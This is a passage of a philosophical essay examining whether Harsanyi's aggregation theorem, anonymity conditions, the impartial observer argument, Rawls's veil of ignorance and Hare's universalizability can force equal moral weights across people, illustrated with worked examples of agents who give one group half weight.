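Group B's half weight depends on the common scale of welfare that the example stipulates, and the theorem contains no such scale. Suppose two health ministers are evaluating the clinic for group B. Weber believes that members of B gain as much from treatment as members of A, but she counts their gains at half. Moreau counts everyone equally, but he believes that any given treatment does members of B half as much good. Weber estimates that the clinic would bring group B 16 units of welfare, which she multiplies by ½ to get 8. Moreau estimates the gain at 8 units and gives it full weight, so he also gets 8.

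Weber and Moreau will agree about every clinic, every gamble on clinics and every plan for building clinics over the next decade, because they have the same preferences, written down in two ways. In general, we can halve the numbers in a person's utility function and double that person's weight without changing any choice. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out, we can therefore always choose scales with the weights built in and call the result an unweighted sum. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) makes the same point about a version of Harsanyi's theorem for large populations. The theorem can't guarantee equal weights unless the sizes of the utility numbers are meaningful.

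This is why money pumps can't penalize Weber's unequal weights. An exploiter who offers trades learns only which ones the agent accepts, and Moreau would have accepted the same trades as Weber. The exploiter therefore can't profit from the inequality or even detect it. For the same reason, no record of choices could prove that Moreau was an egalitarian.

To tell the two ministers apart, we need a scale of welfare that doesn't come from their preferences. If physiologists learned to measure pain and found that members of B suffer as much as members of A, Moreau would have a reason to change his policy, since he had been wrong about a fact, but Weber would not, because she had assumed this all along. Anyone who accuses her of counting people unequally is relying on a similar comparison of welfare between people, whether it comes from a laboratory or from ordinary sympathy.

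The economist Amartya Sen complained that Harsanyi's weights could depend on the particular utility functions people had. In reply, Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, proved a version that covers every possible set of utility functions at once. He added the condition that society's ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities from those two options. The weights are then the same for every set of utility functions, so if Bob has half weight, he keeps it even if his wants change. This answers Sen's complaint but still allows unequal weights. Mongin says that equal weights require a further symmetry condition.

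### Does utility measure welfare?

Sen also objected that expected utilities need not measure welfare even within a single life, an argument the economist John Weymark later made precise. Suppose a person prefers a sure $500 to a 50–50 chance of $1,000 or nothing, and we represent this by scoring nothing at 0, $500 at 0.6 and $1,000 at 1. If these numbers measured welfare, the first $500 would add more (0.6) than the second (0.4). But if we cube the utility of every prospect, the ranking stays the same, while the first $500 now adds 0.216 and the second adds 0.784. The original numbers are more convenient because a gamble's utility is the expected value of its outcomes' utilities, but Sen and Weymark argue that this doesn't make them a measure of welfare.

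If people's utilities don't measure their welfare, Harsanyi's sum of utilities isn't a sum of welfare. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate this with a utility equal to the square root of welfare. Giving two people 5 units of welfare each then scores 2 × √5 ≈ 4.47, while giving one of them 10 and the other nothing scores √10 ≈ 3.16. A utilitarian would call these outcomes equally good, since both contain 10 units. The square-root formula expresses prioritarianism, the view that a gain matters more the worse off its recipient is.

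This makes it harder to infer weights from exchange rates. Under the square-root formula, a small gain to someone at 4 units counts twice as much as the same gain to someone at 16. If the members of group B were the better off, an observer could easily conclude that the prioritarian gave them half weight. But if the two groups swapped positions, the prioritarian's exchange rate would reverse, while an agent who really gave group B half weight would continue to do so.

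Harsanyi was not persuaded. He thought that refusing to call these utilities welfare was an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation", since Sen would evaluate policies by adding them up anyway. Sen had already written an imaginary dialogue about the disagreement. One speaker says that his welfare numbers reflect his own view of people's welfare levels and the gaps between them, and the other objects that he can't relate these numbers to observed behaviour.

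In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves sides with Harsanyi and argues that the dispute is about what "well-being" means. People cannot say whether a cubic package "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide until they decide whether "twice as big" refers to the side, the face or the volume. Greaves suggests that "well-being" was similarly vague before decision theory. People agreed on which lives were better, and to some extent on how much better, but not on an exact scale. Harsanyi was therefore free to adopt the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale, as long as it made the old concept more precise without contradicting it.

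Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, defend Harsanyi without appealing to vagueness. They start with a classical utilitarian who already has comparable welfare numbers and ranks certain outcomes by their sum, and they assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's premises. Given some technical conditions, the welfare numbers must then be von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Any other observer who satisfies the premises must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of the same numbers. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) reaches a related result by assuming both Harsanyi's theorem and a similar one based on how people rank changes from one outcome to another, which together imply that the two kinds of utility coincide.

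These defences work only if we accept a strong claim about risk. If utility measures welfare, a sure amount of welfare is exactly as good for a person as an even chance of double that amount or nothing. Broome, one of Harsanyi's most sympathetic readers, has called this implausible at first sight. Even if the defences succeed, they don't show that everyone's welfare has equal weight. Fleurbaey and Mongin say that they have not shown that the observer's weights are equal. Greaves accepts the criticism that Harsanyi established at most weighted utilitarianism, but sets it aside.

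### Reading comparisons off the weights

The remedy that Greaves offers for a single life might also work between lives. If it is vague how Bob's gains compare with Ann's, perhaps we could define two people's gains as equal in size if they count equally towards the overall good. The weights on that scale would then be equal by definition.

John Broome proposed that where no exact amounts of well-being existed, we can define them by the utilities in the theorem. In a 1971 paper, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey said that Harsanyi's work lets us derive comparisons between people from their own preferences and a social ranking "judged to be fair". Harsanyi had drawn an analogy with probability. A rational person who bets must act as if some hypotheses were likelier than others, even without enough evidence to measure how likely they are. Likewise, anyone who makes coherent social choices must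 act as if one person's gain were larger than another's.

This is partly right, because our judgments about who gains more and about whom to help develop together. But under this definition, Weber is not biased at all. She counts group B's gains at half, so by definition those gains are half as large and she treats everyone equally. A slave-owning state could pass the same test if its preferences were coherent and it gave some positive weight to the slaves. Jeffrey avoids this result only because someone has to judge the ranking fair before reading comparisons off it, and that person must already have an opinion about how much each person should count.

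Greaves's own rule for definitions also counts against this definition. She holds that a new definition should respect what people already mean, and she points out that people do compare lives. Everyone agrees, for example, that a hundred dollars usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. People would also say that a broken leg hurts a foreigner about as much as a citizen. They may be unable to say exactly how much, but counting every kind of harm to one group twice as much would not seem to make their opinions more precise.

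Philosophers still disagree about whether Harsanyi's theorem assumes that one person's good can be compared with another's. Broome argued in 1987 that it does. Jacob Nebel (2022) holds that the theorem neither assumes nor implies such comparisons. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Nebel, because the weights in Harsanyi's sum have already converted each person's good from a private scale into amounts of overall good. Without that conversion, adding Ann's good to Bob's would be like adding a length to a mass. On all of these views, somebody has to supply the conversion rates.

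### Can everyone's scale run from 0 to 1?

Relative utilitarianism gives a formula for weighting people. It scores each person's worst available outcome 0 and best available outcome 1, uses gambles to measure everything in between, and adds up the scores with equal weights. Dhillon and Mertens named the rule in *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999) and derived it from weakened versions of the axioms in Arrow's impossibility theorem. It has attracted economists ever since, and *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) again starts from Harsanyi's theorem and adds axioms to determine the weights.

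In *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, Karni and Weymark (2024) add only one axiom to Harsanyi's to derive equal weights. Suppose Ann prefers p to q, Bob prefers q to p, and nobody else cares. If the two preferences are equally strong, the axiom requires society to be indifferent between p and q. Karni and Weymark measure the strength of a preference by the difference between the two options' utilities on the person's 0-to-1 scale. If moving from q to p raises Ann's utility by 0.3 and lowers Bob's by 0.3, indifference means 0.3 × a<sub>Ann</sub> − 0.3 × a<sub>Bob</sub> = 0, where a<sub>Ann</sub> and a<sub>Bob</sub> are their weights, so the weights are equal. The same reasoning applies to every pair of people. Mongin had thought it impossible to derive equal weights from a single set of preferences, and this result shows that it is possible.

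But the argument works just as well with a biased scale. If Ann's scale runs from 0 to 1 and Bob's from 0 to ½, with the axiom unchanged, a gain of 0.3 for Ann counts as equal in strength to a loss for Bob of 0.6 on his old scale. Society has to be indifferent between them, so Bob has half of Ann's weight on the old scale. The axiom is a reasonable account of impartiality once we know whose preference is stronger, but the equal weighting comes from giving both scales the same length.

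Karni and Weymark openly call their use of the scale a normative judgment, and say that it treats people as if they had the same capacity for well-being even if they do not. They cite the economist Lionel Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that the assumption of equal capacity for satisfaction rests on ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration. They also admit that their arguments for measuring strength this way are contentious.

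Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, start instead from a social planner's choices. Suppose two lotteries affect only Ann and Bob. One gives Ann a chance of her best outcome that is 10 percentage points higher, and the other gives Bob a chance of his that is 20 points higher. If the planner is indifferent between them, the planner's exchange rate is two to one, and Bob has half Ann's weight on the 0-to-1 scale. So choices can reveal weights once someone has chosen the scale. Börgers and Choo state three axioms about such exchange rates and prove that only relative utilitarianism satisfies them all. As Karni and Weymark explain, the proof relies on conditions that link the planner's choices when people have one set of preferences to the planner's choices when they have another. A planner who kept to the two-to-one rate would violate at least one of the axioms but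 would never lose money by doing so.

Scales of equal length can also treat welfare very unequally. Suppose a clinic can either cure Ann's migraine, which would bring her 100 units of welfare, or buy Bob a better lunch, which would bring him 10. If these are the only options, each person's best outcome scores 1 and worst outcome scores 0. Relative utilitarianism is therefore indifferent between the cure and the lunch, and so counts each unit of Bob's welfare ten times as much as each unit of Ann's. Adding options that would be terrible for Bob would shrink the lunch to a small fraction of his scale, so whether the rule weighs welfare sensibly depends on which options are listed.

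Karni and Weymark point out that adding an option can therefore reverse society's ranking of two others. For example, a city might be choosing among projects with the following utilities for Ann and Bob, each measured on a scale of its own:

| Project | Ann | Bob | Score without the stadium | Score with the stadium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 10 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| School | 1 | 10 | 1.1 | 1.05 |
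| Park | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stadium | 20 | 0 | – | 1 |

Without the stadium, the bridge ranks first. When the stadium becomes possible, Ann's scale stretches to include it, everything else on her scale shrinks by half, and the school ranks first. The city doesn't build the stadium in either case. But if it has already chosen the bridge, it will pay a small fee to switch to the school when a developer proposes the stadium, and another to switch back when the developer withdraws. It will then have the bridge again but will have paid two fees.

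The city could avoid this by drawing up one list of all the projects that might ever arise and calculating everyone's scale from it once. Ann and Bob would then have fixed weights, and no one could exploit the city with a series of offers. The same would be true if the city fixed the scales and then gave Bob half weight.

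## Which formal conditions force equal weights, and what do they assume?

If we can measure everyone's welfare on a common scale, we can detect unequal weights by swapping two people's positions and checking whether the agent cares. Anonymity is the condition that the agent should not care, because the swap leaves the outcome equally good. Together with Harsanyi's other premises, anonymity forces equal weights. A better-known way to reach the same result is to consider what we would choose if we didn't know who we were going to be.

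### The swap test

Suppose Ann is the only member of group A and Bob the only member of group B. In the first outcome, Ann has 10 units of welfare and Bob has 4. In the second, Ann has 4 and Bob has 10. The half-weight agent scores the first outcome at 10 + 2 = 12 and the second at 4 + 5 = 9, so it strictly prefers the first, even though the outcomes differ only in who has which level of welfare. An agent with equal weights scores both at 14 and is indifferent.

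The same calculation shows why only equal weights pass. Let Ann's weight be a and Bob's b, and let the two positions be worth u and v. Indifference to the swap means

au + bv = av + bu, or (a − b)(u − v) = 0

If the positions differ, u − v isn't zero, so a must equal b. In larger groups, we can swap one member of A with one member of B. Repeating the test for every pair shows that everyone's weight must be the same.

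d'Aspremont and Mongin, in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, show what the condition adds to Harsanyi's result. They assume that the overall ranking depends only on people's utilities, that it satisfies the independence axiom, and that it improves whenever someone gains and nobody loses. If they also assume continuity, they get a weighted sum in which the weights can be any positive numbers. If they assume anonymity instead, they get a plain sum.

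Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use the same condition, which they call the Principle of Impartiality, to show that nobody can hide a bias in the utility functions. Suppose the overall good is the sum of Ann's utility and Bob's, where each utility depends on that person's level of welfare. If swapping their levels never makes the outcome better or worse, then Bob's utility at any level must equal Ann's utility at that level plus a constant. The constant doesn't affect any choice, so a rise from 4 to 10 counts the same whoever enjoys it. The principle requires us to say when Ann and Bob are equally well off, but not how much better off one of them is. A prioritarian, who gives more weight to gains for the badly off, therefore also satisfies it.

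### Passing the test and losing money

The half-weight agent fails the swap test but is still safe from money pumps. It fails because of a single preference between two different outcomes, and a single preference can't form a cycle.

An agent can also satisfy anonymity and still lose money. Suppose an agent doubles the welfare of whoever is worse off and adds the welfare of whoever is better off. It scores both of the outcomes above at 2 × 4 + 10 = 18, so it satisfies anonymity. Now suppose it applies this rule to expected welfare. A coin toss between the two outcomes gives Ann and Bob an expected welfare of 7 each, which scores 21, so the agent will pay 1 unit of money for a toss. Once the coin has landed, the agent again holds an outcome worth 18 and will pay for another toss. An agent that foresaw the whole series of offers would pay only for the last toss, but it would still end up 1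 unit short.

The agent might reply that it paid for the fairness of a toss. Diamond defended this preference, but the half-weight agent can't share it because its preferences satisfy the expected-utility axioms. Anonymity and coherence are therefore separate requirements, and anyone who wants an agent to satisfy anonymity needs another argument for it.

### An observer who might be anyone

The economists William Vickrey, in 1945, and Harsanyi, in 1953, independently proposed such an argument. Vickrey imagined a person choosing which of several economies to join, with an equal chance of landing in the shoes of each member. He gave the idea one paragraph, and Harsanyi gave it two pages. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, set out to identify everything that the argument assumes. Its main steps are these:

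1. A moral judgment about a society should be impartial.
2. To judge impartially is to judge as one would in complete ignorance of one's own position in that society.
3. Someone in complete ignorance has an equal chance of being each person.
4. A rational person facing such chances ranks societies by expected utility.

If there are n people, each chance is 1/n, and the observer ranks societies by

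(1/n)(U<sub>1</sub> + U<sub>2</sub> + … + U<sub>n</sub>)

This is average utility, which gives the same ranking as total utility as long as the number of people stays the same.

Vickrey's observer doesn't know what income he will have, but he keeps his own tastes. Mongin doubts that this is impartial enough, since the observer would judge a stranger's life by his own preferences. In Harsanyi's version, the observer also takes on the tastes of the person he becomes, and ranks prospects as that person would.

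### Two chances in three of being Ann

The equal weights in this formula come from the equal chances. Suppose the observer thinks he has a 2/3 chance of being Ann and a 1/3 chance of being Bob. He ranks outcomes by ⅔U<sub>Ann</sub> + ⅓U<sub>Bob</sub>, which gives Bob's utility half the weight of Ann's. He values the outcome that favours Ann at 8 and the one that favours Bob at 6, whereas an observer with equal chances would value both at 7. The table applies both sets of chances to the three policies from the earlier example, with utility measured in units of welfare.

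| Policy | Ann, Bob | Expected utility, equal chances | Expected utility, chances 2/3 and 1/3 | Half-weight agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10, 0 | 5 | 6.67 | 10 |
| Q | 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| R | 8, 5 | 6.5 | 7 | 10.5 |

The observer with unequal chances ranks the policies in the order R, P, Q, as the half-weight agent does, and the value he gives each policy is two thirds of the agent's score for it. We can turn any set of positive weights into chances by dividing each weight by their total. A weight of zero means the observer is certain not to be that person. The argument excludes negative weights, because no chance is negative, but it allows every other weighting until someone defends the equal chances.

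A Dutch book argument can't supply that defence, because chances of 2/3 and 1/3 obey the laws of probability just as equal chances do. As Mongin points out, neither de Finetti's argument nor the later axioms for subjective probability determine which probabilities a person should have. Evidence can't correct the observer's probabilities either, since no lottery ever assigned people their identities. The philosopher John Rawls similarly objected in 1971 that there were no objective grounds for assuming an equal chance of being any given person.

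Harsanyi relied on a rule, associated with Laplace, that someone in complete ignorance should treat every possibility as equally likely. The rule has a familiar problem, which is that its answer depends on how we list the possibilities. Suppose group A has three million members and group B has one million. An observer who lists persons gives each person the same chance. An observer who lists groups gives each group a chance of one half, so each member of B gets three times the chance of each member of A. Harsanyi's result requires the observer to list persons, and it is hard to see a reason for doing so except that we think persons should count equally.

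Mongin concludes that the argument confuses two ideas of impartiality: ignorance of who one is and equal treatment of people. If the equal chances are meant to describe ignorance, they rest on Laplace's doubtful rule. If they are meant to express equal treatment, the argument assumes the equal weights it was supposed to prove. Karni's 1998 version at least makes this assumption explicit, because one of its axioms requires the observer to give everyone the same probability.

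Mongin's own version lets each observer have whatever probabilities his preferences reveal. Suppose an observer who is told he has an equal chance of being Ann or Bob values a unit of Ann's utility the same as a unit of Bob's. If he counts Ann's utility twice as much as Bob's when he ranks societies, we can infer that he ranks them as if he were twice as likely to be Ann. The weights then have a definite meaning, but they are usually unequal and differ between observers. Mongin admits that this conclusion may seem unpalatable.

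Observers might disagree even if they all used equal chances. In Mongin's adaptation of a fable by La Fontaine, a rich and worried banker would rather be a poor and lighthearted shoemaker, and the shoemaker would rather be the banker, though each may understand the other's life perfectly. Harsanyi thought that psychological laws would eventually make all observers agree, but Mongin replies that predicting how well a life satisfies the person who lives it isn't the same as preferring to live it. He concludes that no version of the theorem gets all the way from impartiality to utilitarianism.

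Giving the observer an equal chance of being each person doesn't fix the scale of each person's utility. Hammond (2013), in *Extending the Original Position*, shows that we can still multiply the utility function for each type of person by a different positive factor. If Bob's factor is ½, an observer with equal chances values the outcome that favours Ann at 5 + 1 = 6 and the one that favours Bob at 2 + 2.5 = 4.5, which is the same ranking as giving Bob half weight. If we made everyone else's factor small enough, we could make one person a dictator over any finite set of options. Hammond's remedy is to let the observer choose between different chances of becoming each person, which forces him to say whether he would rather be Ann at one level or Bob at another. This would reveal the factor of ½, but it would not detect an observer who expected to be Ann.

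### Accidents of birth and chances in life

Harsanyi treated an observer's risk of turning out to be one person rather than another as interchangeable with the ordinary risks each person faces in life. Suppose a hospital has one kidney machine, which would raise either Ann's utility or Bob's from 0 to 1. If the hospital gives it to Ann, an observer with an equal chance of being Ann or Bob has a ½ chance of getting it. If the hospital tosses a coin, his chance is still ½, so he sees no advantage in the toss. Harsanyi argued in 1975 that the "great lottery of (pre-)life" had already given each child an equal chance of being anyone.

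Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2009), in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, keep the two kinds of risk apart. Each person satisfies the independence axiom for risks in life, and the observer satisfies it only for the risk of being one person rather than another. Provided that no option under consideration is worse than another for everyone, the observer ranks options by

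V = z<sub>1</sub>φ<sub>1</sub>(U<sub>1</sub>) + … + z<sub>n</sub>φ<sub>n</sub>(U<sub>n</sub>)

Here z<sub>1</sub> is the observer's chance of being the first person, U<sub>1</sub> is that person's expected utility, and φ<sub>1</sub> is an increasing function that converts this utility into the observer's valuation. If φ is the square root for both Ann and Bob, giving Ann the machine outright scores ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. Tossing a coin gives each of them an expected utility of ½ and scores √0.5 ≈ 0.71, so the observer prefers the toss. If the observer doesn't care which kind of risk he faces, the formula reduces to Harsanyi's.

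This more general theorem leaves more room for unequal treatment than the original. The chances can be unequal, because Grant and colleagues derive their formula for any chances and treat Harsanyi's equal ones as an extra claim outside their subject. The conversion functions can also differ. Even with equal chances, an observer who leaves Ann's utility unchanged and halves Bob's would reproduce the two-to-one weighting. We can't simply ban such differences as bias, because Grant and colleagues introduced them to allow for different attitudes to risk. If Ann is comfortable with risk and Bob hates it, an observer might reasonably prefer facing a gamble as Ann to facing the same gamble as Bob.

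### Rawls's veil

Rawls also asked people to choose principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their place in it, but he rejected the use of probabilities there. He argued that they should choose the society whose worst position is best. He compared positions by goods such as liberties and income rather than by welfare, but if we apply his rule to the welfare figures in the table, the worst positions under P, Q and R are 0, 6 and 5, so it selects Q. It ranks the outcome that favours Ann and the one that favours Bob equally, because the worst position in each is 4.

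Rawls therefore gets past the swap test by withholding the names, without assuming equal chances. A half-weight agent that couldn't tell who belonged to group B couldn't apply its weights, but it would apply them again as soon as the veil was lifted. To object, we have to say why the agent should ignore information it has. Rawls would answer that a person's race or class is irrelevant to justice, which the agent denies. Mongin similarly notes that the step from impartiality to ignorance in Harsanyi's argument isn't logically compelling.

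### Is group membership part of the position?

Someone who wants to keep the half weight may accept anonymity but dispute what counts as a position. If belonging to group A is part of Ann's position, then exchanging positions with her puts Bob in group A with 10 units of welfare and Ann in group B with 4. The agent scores this outcome at 10 + 2 = 12, the same as before the swap. It can claim to be impartial, since it would also give Ann's welfare half weight if she were in group B.

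The word "position" is loose enough to allow this. Mongin distinguishes three things it might refer to: a person's name, a person's properties, or the causes of a person's preferences. Sometimes a fair swap has to include group membership. In an example from Sen, one person is a devout Muslim and the other a devout Hindu, and both will be served either pork or beef. We can't judge what a beef dinner is like for the Hindu if we imagine eating it with the Muslim's beliefs. But the welfare figures already include the distress that the beef causes, and the half-weight agent wants group membership to count a second time, after welfare has been measured.

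d'Aspremont and Mongin exclude this with welfarism, the condition that the ranking of outcomes depends only on the utilities that people get in them. The table compares an agent that gives half weight to Bob himself with an agent that gives half weight to whoever is a member of B.

| Ann | Bob | Half weight for Bob | Half weight for members of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| In A, welfare 10 | In B, welfare 4 | 12 | 12 |
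| In A, welfare 4 | In B, welfare 10 | 9 | 9 |
| In B, welfare 10 | In A, welfare 4 | 12 | 9 |
| In B, welfare 4 | In A, welfare 10 | 9 | 12 |

The agent that discounts Bob by name satisfies welfarism, because its score depends only on how much welfare Ann and Bob each have. It fails the swap test, because it prefers Ann to have the 10 units. The agent that discounts members of B passes the swap test if membership is part of the position. But it violates welfarism, because it scores the top row at 12 and the third row at 9 even though Ann has 10 units and Bob has 4 in both. Neither agent can keep its discount if we require both anonymity and welfarism.

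An agent that weights people by membership also behaves oddly when membership can change. It would pay up to 3 units of money to move from the third row to the top one, which gives Ann and Bob new passports but leaves both as well off as before. This preference violates the Pareto condition in Harsanyi's theorem, since it ranks one outcome above another that is just as good for everyone. It isn't a money pump, because the agent cares about who is in which group and would refuse to pay to change back. If the groups depend on something fixed, such as place of birth, the two lower rows never become available, and the agents in the table make all the same choices.

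Welfarism excludes facts about people that most of us think should count, as well as facts, such as race, that most of us think should not. Suppose a court can award damages either to the person who was injured or to the person who caused the injury, and the two outcomes have the same welfare levels with the people swapped. Almost everyone would want the court to prefer the victim, but under welfarism and anonymity the awards are equally good in themselves. Neither condition gives a way to decide which facts should count.

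### Who can be swapped?

Anonymity always applies to a particular set of people. A government might be indifferent to any exchange of positions between two citizens, or between two foreigners, but refuse to consider an exchange between a citizen and a foreigner. The swap test then makes all citizens' weights equal and all foreigners' weights equal, but it doesn't determine how the two groups' weights compare. The government can count every citizen at 1 and every foreigner at ½ and still treat all its citizens alike.

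The government can keep weighting citizens and foreigners unequally only if it excludes every exchange between them. If it allowed a single citizen to change places with a single foreigner, those two would need equal weights, and so would everybody else who could change places with either of them. The same problem would arise if a person with two passports could change places with any citizen and any foreigner, because her weight would have to equal each of theirs. The government would have to count her with the citizens or with the foreigners, or put her in a third category whose members could change places only with each other.

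The same question arises about who the impartial observer might turn out to be. Vickrey's observer might become any member of the economy he joins, and Harsanyi's any member of the society. If a decision also affects people elsewhere, the observer has no chance of being one of them, so their welfare has no weight in his average. Sen made this objection to Rawls, and he called a procedure "closed" if it is impartial only among the members of a fixed group. Such a procedure neglects outsiders affected by the group's decisions, and it can't correct a prejudice that the whole group shares. Sen borrowed an example from Adam Smith, who discussed societies in which custom made killing infants acceptable.

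Sen's alternative was "open impartiality", which invites scrutiny from people outside the group. Bréban and Gilardone (2020) explain that he said he had taken the idea from Smith's impartial spectator. Others have questioned his reading of Smith and his criticism of Rawls, and *Sen on Open and Closed Impartiality* (2025) argues that Rawls's theory has plenty of room for open impartiality. But inviting outsiders to comment doesn't guarantee them equal weight. A government could listen carefully to foreigners' objections, learn exactly how much a policy would hurt them, and still count that harm at half.

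The set of eligible people is even harder to fix when a decision affects who will exist. Suppose one policy produces a population of two people with 10 units of welfare each, and another produces three people with 8 each. An observer who could only be someone who exists prefers the smaller population, because its average is higher. Hammond includes everyone who might exist in the lottery and gives non-existence a utility of zero. With three possible people, the smaller population is worth 20/3, or about 6.7, and the larger one is worth 8. Both observers are coherent and give everyone on their list an equal chance, but they make opposite choices because the first leaves out the person who doesn't exist in the smaller population.

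## Is unequal weighting inconsistent in some deeper sense?

Coherence alone doesn't require equal weights. Someone who wants them has to add anonymity, or an equal chance of being anyone, and an agent that gives group B half weight can reject that assumption. Several philosophers have argued that it can't do so consistently, because anyone who makes moral judgments, or who acts for reasons at all, has already accepted premises that make other people count. An agent that discounts some of them would then contradict itself even if its preferences were fully coherent.

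### What "ought" commits a person to

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare argued that moral judgments have two logical features. They are prescriptive, which means that a person who sincerely says "I ought to do this" is telling herself to do it. They are also universalizable, which means that a person contradicts herself if she judges two situations differently while admitting that they share all their general properties. A general property is one we can describe without naming any individual.

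Universalizability rules out weights attached to names. Weber, the health minister who counts group B's gains at half, can't say that she ought to count Bob at half because he is Bob. She has to cite a property of his and count everyone else who has it at half too. But universalizability allows that property to be his poverty or the colour of his skin. Hare insisted that a universal principle could be as specific as anyone liked. "Always give true evidence on oath" covers fewer cases than "always tell the truth", but both are universal because neither refers to a particular person.

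Nationality is a slightly harder case. A rule that French patients count double fails because it names a country, but a rule that every government should count its own citizens double passes because it names none. A French minister who adopts the second rule must agree that a German minister ought to give French patients half the weight of German ones, but many people would accept that without much discomfort.

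Hare's argument is stronger once he combines the two features. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* retells his main example, in which A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors imprison their debtors. If B just decides to imprison A, we may have no argument against him. If he says that he *ought* to, he accepts a principle under which C should imprison B, and he probably can't prescribe that sincerely. The argument still applies if B owes nobody anything, because he must prescribe prison for himself in the hypothetical case where he is in A's situation.

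Weber faces the same test. Suppose she belongs to group A and says that governments ought to build a clinic that brings her own group 10 units of welfare rather than one that would bring group B 16. She must then prescribe the same choice for the case in which she is one of the patients in B who go without. Most people would hesitate to prescribe that, and many defenders of discrimination have probably never asked themselves whether they would.

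### The fanatic

Some people would not hesitate. In "Toleration and Fanaticism", a chapter of *Freedom and Reason*, Hare (1963) discussed a Nazi who pursues an ideal at the expense of everyone's interests, including his own. Hare imagined showing a Nazi convincing documents that his real parents were Jewish. An ordinary Nazi would start looking for reasons to change his principles, but a fanatic would ask the authorities to send him and his family to the camps.

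Hare conceded in 1963 that his argument did not work against this man, who prescribes the same treatment for everyone with the relevant property and makes no exception for himself. *Can Fanaticism Be Distinguished from Moral Idealism?* (1977) traces the concession to a sharp division in Hare's theory between interests and ideals. The logic of "ought" constrains people pursuing their interests, but it does not rule out becoming a fanatic about an ideal.

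A fanatic in Hare's sense can be nonviolent. Weber qualifies if she would accept half weight for herself as a member of B, and a fixed weighting already commits her to that because it applies to whoever belongs to the group. The same consistency protects her from a money pump and lets her pass Hare's test.

### Making other people's preferences one's own

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare tried to close the gap. His revised argument runs roughly as follows:

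1. To say that I ought to do something is to prescribe it for every situation of the same kind, including those in which I occupy another person's place.
2. In that person's place, I would have that person's preferences.
3. If I fully know what I would prefer in some hypothetical situation, I now have a preference about that situation with the same direction and the same strength.
4. The conflict between other people and me has therefore become a conflict among my own preferences, and I should settle it by balancing them.
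5. An ideal is a preference too, so it counts in proportion to its strength, whoever holds it.

The result is preference utilitarianism, the view that we ought to do whatever best satisfies everyone's preferences, added up with equal weights. In "Ethical Theory and Utilitarianism", reprinted in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), Hare claimed to derive both equal and positive weights from the logic of moral concepts alone. He reasoned that the weights had to be positive because he might occupy any of the roles himself.

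The essay deals with the fanatic by separating two roles. A person making a moral judgment must set aside all her own desires and ideals, but she may count them again, on equal terms with everybody else's, as one of the people affected. Weber's conviction that group B matters less would then be one preference among millions, and it would not determine how she added up the rest.

Equal weights of this kind don't necessarily protect group B. Suppose a million residents each have a preference of strength 1.5 for keeping 10,000 members of B out of their city, and each of those members has a preference of strength 100 for living there. The preferences for exclusion add up to 1.5 million and those against to 1 million, so equal weighting favours exclusion. Hare accepted that if a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews were intense enough to outweigh all the suffering, it ought to be satisfied, but he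 replied that no actual Nazi had such intense desires, and that our moral intuitions developed for ordinary cases and are a poor guide to fantastic ones. This is a reasonable defence of the theory as practical advice, but it makes a persecuted minority's safety depend on a guess about how strongly other people feel.

Hare's argument depends most on the premise about hypothetical preferences. Coetzee's (1992) thesis on Hare identifies it as an addition to the two formal features on which *Freedom and Reason* had relied. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, calls it Conditional Reflection, a name he takes from Allan Gibbard. Hare thought it was true by definition, because to call some hypothetical person "I" is partly to take that person's side. Rabinowicz doubts this. I know that if I were a sadist I would want to cause pain, but knowing that doesn't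 make me want now to cause pain in that case. He suggests that the principle may instead be a requirement of rationality for people who are confident in their own judgment, with exceptions for preferences they consider corrupt.

Weber could try to use the same exception. She knows that as a member of B she would object to half weight, and she may regard that objection as mistaken. But she would find it harder to say this about a B patient's wish to be free of pain, which is no more corrupt than her own. She would have to say that nothing is wrong with the wish and that it still matters half as much, which Conditional Reflection forbids because it requires the same strength.

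A Dutch book argument supports a similar principle for beliefs. Bas van Fraassen showed in 1984 that a bookmaker can exploit someone whose beliefs conditional on a situation differ from those she knows she would hold in it, provided that she gives the situation some chance of occurring. Rabinowicz once suggested that an analogous argument might work for preferences. But there is no chance that Weber will turn out to occupy exactly the position another person occupies now, so nobody can settle a bet on it. Rabinowicz concludes that a Dutch book seems impossible in the cases that Hare needs.

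### Three wishes that never meet

Rabinowicz mainly discusses a different gap in the argument, which appears even if we grant Conditional Reflection. In one example, a teacher has agreed to meet two students, John and Mary, who are waiting for him at the department. His preference for cycling there has strength 4. Their preferences that he drive and arrive sooner have strengths 3 and 2. Since 4 − 3 − 2 = −1, a preference utilitarian would tell him to drive.

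After imagining himself in each student's place, the teacher has three preferences. He wants to cycle in the actual situation, and he wants not to cycle in the situation where he is John or in the one where he is Mary. These preferences don't conflict, because they are about different situations. Two of those situations will never occur, so he can cycle today without frustrating any of the three preferences.

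Universalizability requires the teacher to prescribe the same thing for all three situations, but it doesn't determine what that is. Hare's method was to take one preference and try extending it to the other situations. The teacher then compares his wish to cycle with John's opposing preference in one situation and Mary's in another, and it is stronger than each. So he cycles, without ever weighing his wish against the students' combined strength of 5.

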